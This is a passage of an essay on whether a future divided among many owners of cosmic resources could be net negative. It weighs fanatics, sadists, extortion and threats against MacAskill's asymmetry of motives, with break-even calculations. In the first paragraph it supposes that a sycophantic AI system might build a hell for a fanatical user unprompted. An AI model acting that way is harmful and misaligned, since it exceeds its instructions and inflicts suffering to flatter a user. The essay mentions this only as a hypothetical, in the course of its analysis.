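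Hardly any believer would draw this conclusion. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed that people build a hell, and most would consider the idea blasphemous, because Christianity and Islam reserve judgement for God. Many Christians also deny that punishment is eternal. The worry is about a few fanatics who want to make scripture literally true. Some of them might also want to watch, since the theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned. An overly sycophantic AI system might even build a hell for such a person without being told to, because its user expects one to exist.

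Fanatics are more worrying than ordinary sadists in one respect. People with sadistic or psychopathic traits are usually self-centred, so they may spend most of their galaxies on themselves. Fanatics are often willing to die for a cause, and some have very large ambitions, such as a thousand-year Reich or a worldwide caliphate.

### MacAskill's asymmetry of motives

MacAskill bases his case for optimism in *What We Owe the Future* on an asymmetry in what people want. He told 80,000 Hours that some people systematically pursue good things because they are good, but very few pursue bad things because they are bad. People mostly do harm out of self-interest, as a side effect, or because they wrongly believe they are doing good.

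MacAskill applies this to the best and worst possible futures. It isn't hard to imagine a nearly ideal future coming about because people think carefully about what is best and then do it. The worst future would require everyone to decide together to make the world as bad as possible, which is very hard to believe. He grants that the worst future would be worse than the best one would be good, but thinks the difference in likelihood matters more. He considers the evidence on the value of the future weak overall, but finds this argument powerful.

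The argument works well against the worst possible future, but a divided future can be net negative without being near the worst. One owner with a large enough share can make dolorium even if everyone else disapproves. The interviewer Rob Wiblin jokes that effective sadists might find it hard to cooperate unless they agreed to torment only outsiders, but an owner with a secure galaxy wouldn't need to cooperate with anyone.

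### Whether the asymmetry survives when a small share is enough

A version of the asymmetry still holds. If ordinary uses of a star are worth close to nothing, whether the total is positive or negative depends on how much the people who want the most happiness own compared with the people who want the most suffering. MacAskill's claim about motives concerns these two groups. If the first group owns 1% of the universe, the second owns 0.1%, and p and w are both 1, the future is worth +0.9% of the best possible one. That loses more than 99% of the possible value, but it is still much better than a future worth nothing.

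However, "very few" may still be too many if p × w is large. The same future is worth exactly zero if p × w is 10, and about −9% on the same scale if it is 100. MacAskill thinks the worst future is worse than the best is good, so on his view p × w should be above 1, and the hedonium makers need a correspondingly larger lead.

Benign owners may not aim for the best use of their resources. Most kindness is directed at family, friends and neighbours, and few people want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill can't think of anyone who came to power and then hired moral philosophers to find out whether their ideology was wrong, but he knows of many who tried to make their ideology permanent.

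Retributivists also complicate the argument, because they pursue suffering as something just rather than something bad, and would say they do good things because they are good. Althaus and colleagues find that ideological fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and many participants had sincere moral convictions. This is evidence that conscience doesn't reliably prevent mass killing. It is weaker evidence of a demand for dolorium, because the killers mostly wanted to get rid of their victims, and their cruelty often served to frighten others or extract confessions.

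The wish to hurt seems easier to satisfy than the wish to help, which supports the optimist's view. A sadist who wants an audience, or someone who wants to punish particular people, needs only a tiny part of a galaxy, while someone who wants everyone to be happy can always use more resources. If nearly all malevolent owners are so easily satisfied, their average harm per star could be very low.

An average is sensitive to exceptions, though, for the same reason that a few hedonium makers could supply most of the happiness. If one malevolent owner in a thousand wants unlimited suffering and knows how to produce it, the malevolent average is at least 0.1% of the possible suffering, whatever the other 999 do. If no benign owner aims at the most happiness, one such exception could be enough to outweigh the benign majority. About 250 million stars, a two-thousandth of a single galaxy, could support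 as many human minds in agony as there would be happy people in common-sense utopias around all 10²² stars.

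## How large a malevolent share might be, and what threats and payments would change

There seems to be no published estimate of the malevolent share. The closest figures are for fanatics or dictatorships rather than people who want others to suffer, and some are probabilities rather than shares. Comparing them with the break-even table still shows roughly how large the harm ratio, R, would have to be for groups of this size to outweigh the benign majority.

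### Counting fanatics and dictatorships

Althaus and colleagues, who ran the survey about creating a hell, also estimate how many people are ideological fanatics. By this they mean people who combine absolute certainty with hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use violence. Since few surveys measure all of this, they mostly rely on support for ideological violence, and add up rough figures for the main movements:

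- 200 to 250 million Christian fundamentalists
- about 400 million radical Muslims
- 50 to 400 million extreme ethno-nationalists
- 5 to 50 million radical communists and others on the far left

After allowing for overlap, the estimate is 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6% to 12% of the world's population. Gallup data from 2008 to 2010 give a similar number, about 760 million adults who thought that individuals or small groups are sometimes justified in killing civilians. But much of the survey data is old, the figure for ethno-nationalists is close to a guess, and people who endorse violence in a survey may never act on it.

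A group's share of people equals its share of resources only if everyone gets the same amount. In 2018, MacAskill imagined giving each of ten billion people an equal part of the universe and letting them trade. Each person would start with two of the 20 billion galaxies, and fanatics would together start with 6% to 12% of them.

Power today is distributed very differently. Althaus and colleagues consider only three authoritarian states clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan). Together, these states have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its GDP. If economic power at the time of space settlement determines how cosmic resources are divided, the GDP share is the more relevant figure.

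Althaus has also made a much larger extrapolation, which he calls naive. Autocracies of all kinds produce perhaps 20% to 25% of world GDP, so they might control the same share of the future if they never reform and keep their relative position. He adds that such regimes might cause fairly little suffering, since most people in China, for example, are probably doing fairly well.

### From fanatics to malevolent owners

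Many fanatics want others to obey, convert or disappear, not to suffer, so they aren't malevolent in the sense used here. Autocrats fit that definition even less, since many of them mainly want to stay in power.

The error could also go the other way. In the hell survey, between 11% and 25% of participants, depending on the country, consistently supported creating a hell. That is more than the 6% to 12% of people estimated to be fanatics, so if both figures are roughly right, many people who want endless punishment aren't fanatics.

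Nobody knows what fraction of each group is malevolent, so the table below covers two cases, one where the whole group is and one where a tenth is. Everyone else counts as benign. The last two columns give the harm ratio above which the future would be net negative.

| Group | Fraction of the total | R, if all are malevolent | R, if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly fanatical states, by GDP | 0.5% | 199 | about 2,000 |
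| Fanatics, by population | 6–12% | 7–16 | 82–166 |
| Autocracies, by GDP | 20–25% | 3–4 | 39–49 |

In the bleak case described earlier, where benign owners produce very little happiness and R is 500, every figure in the table except the 2,000 is low enough to make the future net negative. In the hopeful case, where malevolent owners torment a few enemies and R is 0.01, none of these groups comes close to making the future net negative. Our uncertainty about R is much larger than the differences between the rows.

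The fractions could also change a great deal before anyone settles another galaxy. Althaus and colleagues expect dogmatism to slow a society's science and drive away its best researchers, and note that fanatics find it hard to form alliances. But fanatics have often seized power through coups, and they may be more willing to endure hardship to expand. If powerful AI arrives soon, fanatics would have less time to fall behind.

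### Holding a part and holding everything

Most published probabilities are for a regime controlling the whole world. Stephen Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, first put the chance of permanent totalitarian control at about 1 in 30,000. He multiplied a 10% chance that someone invents an AI system that gives its owner a decisive advantage by a 3% chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian and a 1% chance that the regime then makes its rule permanent.

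The revised profile, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, uses different steps. It gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone tries to use it that way, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The result is about 0.3% over the next century, roughly a hundred times the original estimate. The profile describes these inputs as very uncertain, and the two estimates differ so much that neither deserves much weight.

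Althaus objected to the original figure partly because it left out regimes that don't control everything. He thinks there may be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a significant part of the universe and causes suffering on an astronomical scale.

A malevolent regime must be at least as likely to control some cosmic resources as to control all of them, because controlling all of them includes controlling some. Controlling some is probably much more likely, because a regime can keep its own territory by being too dangerous to attack, without defeating every rival. North Korea has a GDP of around $30 billion and still deters countries hundreds of times richer. An 80,000 Hours profile points out that a regime also doesn't need to invent the crucial technology first, because it could buy, copy or steal it later. The profile suggests that capturing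 one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

Internal opposition might not end such a regime either. According to Althaus and colleagues, popular protest has never brought down the most totalitarian and fanatical governments. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. A ruler with advanced surveillance who could live indefinitely would be even harder to remove. Other powers might leave the regime alone because they respect its sovereignty, fear a war, or doubt that its digital victims can suffer.

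All of this assumes that several powers survive the arrival of very advanced AI. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave that a 74% chance.

A small chance of a large malevolent share can have the same expected value as a certain small share. Suppose R is 99, so the break-even share is 1%, and the value of an all-benign future is 1. If there is a 1% chance that malevolent owners hold 20% of everything, and otherwise they hold nothing, the expected value is about +0.8. If they are certain to hold 0.2%, it is also about +0.8. But only the first case could lead to a net negative future, with a 1% chance of one worth −19.

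### Paying malevolent owners to stop

Benign owners who can't conquer the malevolent share might be able to buy it out. Suppose malevolent owners hold 1% of resources and R is 200. The total value is then

0.99 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01.

If the malevolent owners stopped and left their galaxies empty, the total would be +0.99, so the majority would gain even if it paid them almost any price to do so. It could give them half the universe to fill with palaces, and the total would still be +0.49. Even if it gave away everything it owned, the total would be zero, which is better than −1.01.

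Many malevolent owners might accept such an offer. Althaus and colleagues think self-centred sadists would probably be easier to buy out than fanatics. Someone who enjoys cruelty but would prefer a larger empire might stop in return for another 2% of the universe, which would leave a total of +0.97. A sadist who mainly wants a spectacle might settle for a convincing performance by machines that feel nothing.

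However, payment can't persuade an owner who wants only suffering to accept less of it, because they value a galaxy only for the suffering it can produce. The two sides could still swap galaxies if each found the other's more convenient, but the swap would add happiness without removing any suffering.

Forethought calls two moral views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could share a society of blissful, wise people. No such compromise exists between someone who wants a mind to be as happy as possible and someone who wants it to suffer as much as possible. The owners who would refuse any payment are also the most likely to make dolorium (matter optimized for suffering), so paying all the others to give up their plans might prevent very little of the suffering, even if it removed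 most malevolent owners.

Fanatics often hold what psychologists call sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything, and offering them money can make them more hostile. A retributivist who sees torment as justice could take a bribe as proof that the majority is corrupt.

The majority also needs to know that the owner has kept the bargain. Althaus and colleagues argue that people find a fanatic's threats easier to believe than their promises, because someone who considers you evil has little reason to keep their word to you. Distance would also make cheating hard to detect. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break. If so, the owner's ships might have to carry machines that enforce the agreement wherever they go. Without some such enforcement, the majority could give up half the universe and get nothing in return.

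### How payment rewards extortion

If the majority will give up almost anything to prevent suffering, other people have a reason to threaten to cause it. Suppose the majority gives one sadist 2% of the universe to stop, and ten owners who never wanted anyone to suffer then demand 2% each. Satisfying all eleven would take 22%, and there is no reason to expect the demands to end there.

One option is to pay only sincere sadists. They would cause suffering even if nobody could pay them, so paying them not to prevents suffering that would otherwise happen. An extortionist threatens to cause suffering only because someone might pay to prevent it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without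 Alice.

This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, because an extortionist has an incentive to pose as a sadist. MacAskill points out that a group could go further by changing its own values, or by committing itself to do what others consider bad unless they pay. Someone who deliberately became a sadist would pass any test of sincerity. The majority would have to consider why they changed, and refuse to pay anyone who did it for the money. It would also have to accept that some of the people it refuses really will torment their victims.

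Refusing all payments removes the incentive to threaten, if everyone believes the refusal. But it also means turning down deals with sincere sadists who would have stopped if paid. With a 1% share and an R of 200, refusing leaves the total at −1.01, when a small payment could have raised it to nearly +1. So whether paying is a better policy than refusing depends on how many extortionists it would attract for each sadist it stopped.

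### Malevolence without malevolent people

Carrying out a threat can do as much harm as sadism, even if nobody involved wanted anyone to suffer. Threats might be carried out because one side misjudges the other's resolve, or because both sides committed in advance, one to punishing refusal and the other to never giving in.

The break-even formula needs only a small change. Let t be the fraction of all resources that people use to carry out threats, and x the fraction that benign owners lose to extortion and that the new owners use for nothing of value. If carried-out threats do as much harm per unit as malevolent owners do, the future breaks even when

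m + t = (1 − x) / (1 + R).

With an R of 99 and no extortion, the future becomes net negative once m and t together exceed 1%. If benign owners have lost half of all resources to extortion, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, in which case they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

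Carried-out threats may do more or less harm per star than sadism. A sadist might waste resources on an audience or a particular enemy, whereas a threatener has reason to choose whatever the target hates most per unit of resources, which points to a higher R. But carrying out a threat doesn't directly benefit the threatener, so they would want to use as few stars as possible. Some threats also wouldn't involve suffering, such as a threat to burn the holy books of a group that cares most about them.

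Even a small risk of carried-out threats can matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that bargaining breaks down and people then spend 2% of all resources on carrying out threats. The expected value of t is 0.1%. If R is 99 and nothing else goes wrong, this lowers the expected value of the future by 10%.

We know very little about how likely any of this is. Forethought says that researchers have published little about threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely, and that its own authors haven't studied them in depth. Moorhouse explains in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely. MacAskill argues that trade and compromise keep the expected value of the future comfortably above 1% of the best possible, but he sets suffering risks aside and calls this "a big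 caveat".

### What threats do on different moral views

Forethought considers what happens if carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful fraction of future resources. Its conclusions are about whether we should expect a mostly great future, meaning one worth more than half as much as the best feasible future.

| View | If bads don't weigh heavily | If bads weigh heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, joint aggregation | Likely | Unlikely |
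| Ceiling on value, separate aggregation | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| No ceiling, including linear views | Uncertain | Unlikely |

A future that isn't mostly great can still be much better than nothing. On a linear view, threats destroy a fraction t × (1 + R) of the value of an all-benign future. If t is 0.1%, they destroy 0.2% of that value when R is 1, 10% when R is 99, and all of it when R is 999. So someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally and expects them to take similar resources to produce can regard occasional carried-out threats as a terrible but limited loss. Someone with a high enough R should expect the same threats to make the future net negative.

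Separate aggregation is the exception, because threats, like sadism, can then cancel the value of the future even if bads have no extra weight.

The last row is "uncertain" more because of trade than because of threats. Two groups with linear views usually want to use every galaxy in their own way, so they gain little from bargaining. Forethought thinks that if threats could be reliably prevented, linear views would be the only ones on which compromise still failed to produce a mostly great future.

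### What prevention would take

One proposal is to redirect threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes giving an AI agent that bargains for someone a second goal, which it protects as strongly as the original. A threat might then target the second goal and do less damage if carried out. This would help only if others believed that the agent really cared about the second goal, and it would do nothing about those who want to cause suffering for its own sake.

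Althaus and colleagues would prefer a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on anyone who hasn't agreed to it. It would cover sadists and retributivists as well as extortionists, and the majority could justify using a large share of its resources to enforce it. If R is 200, using 10% of all resources for enforcement would be worthwhile if it prevented torment that would have used more than about 0.05% of resources. But they leave open how to enforce the law between galaxies, and Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

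If an authority were strong enough to enforce the law everywhere, the people it was meant to restrain would have reason to seize it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. A totalitarian world government need not be malevolent, but if it were, no benign majority would be left to outweigh the suffering it caused or pay to stop it.
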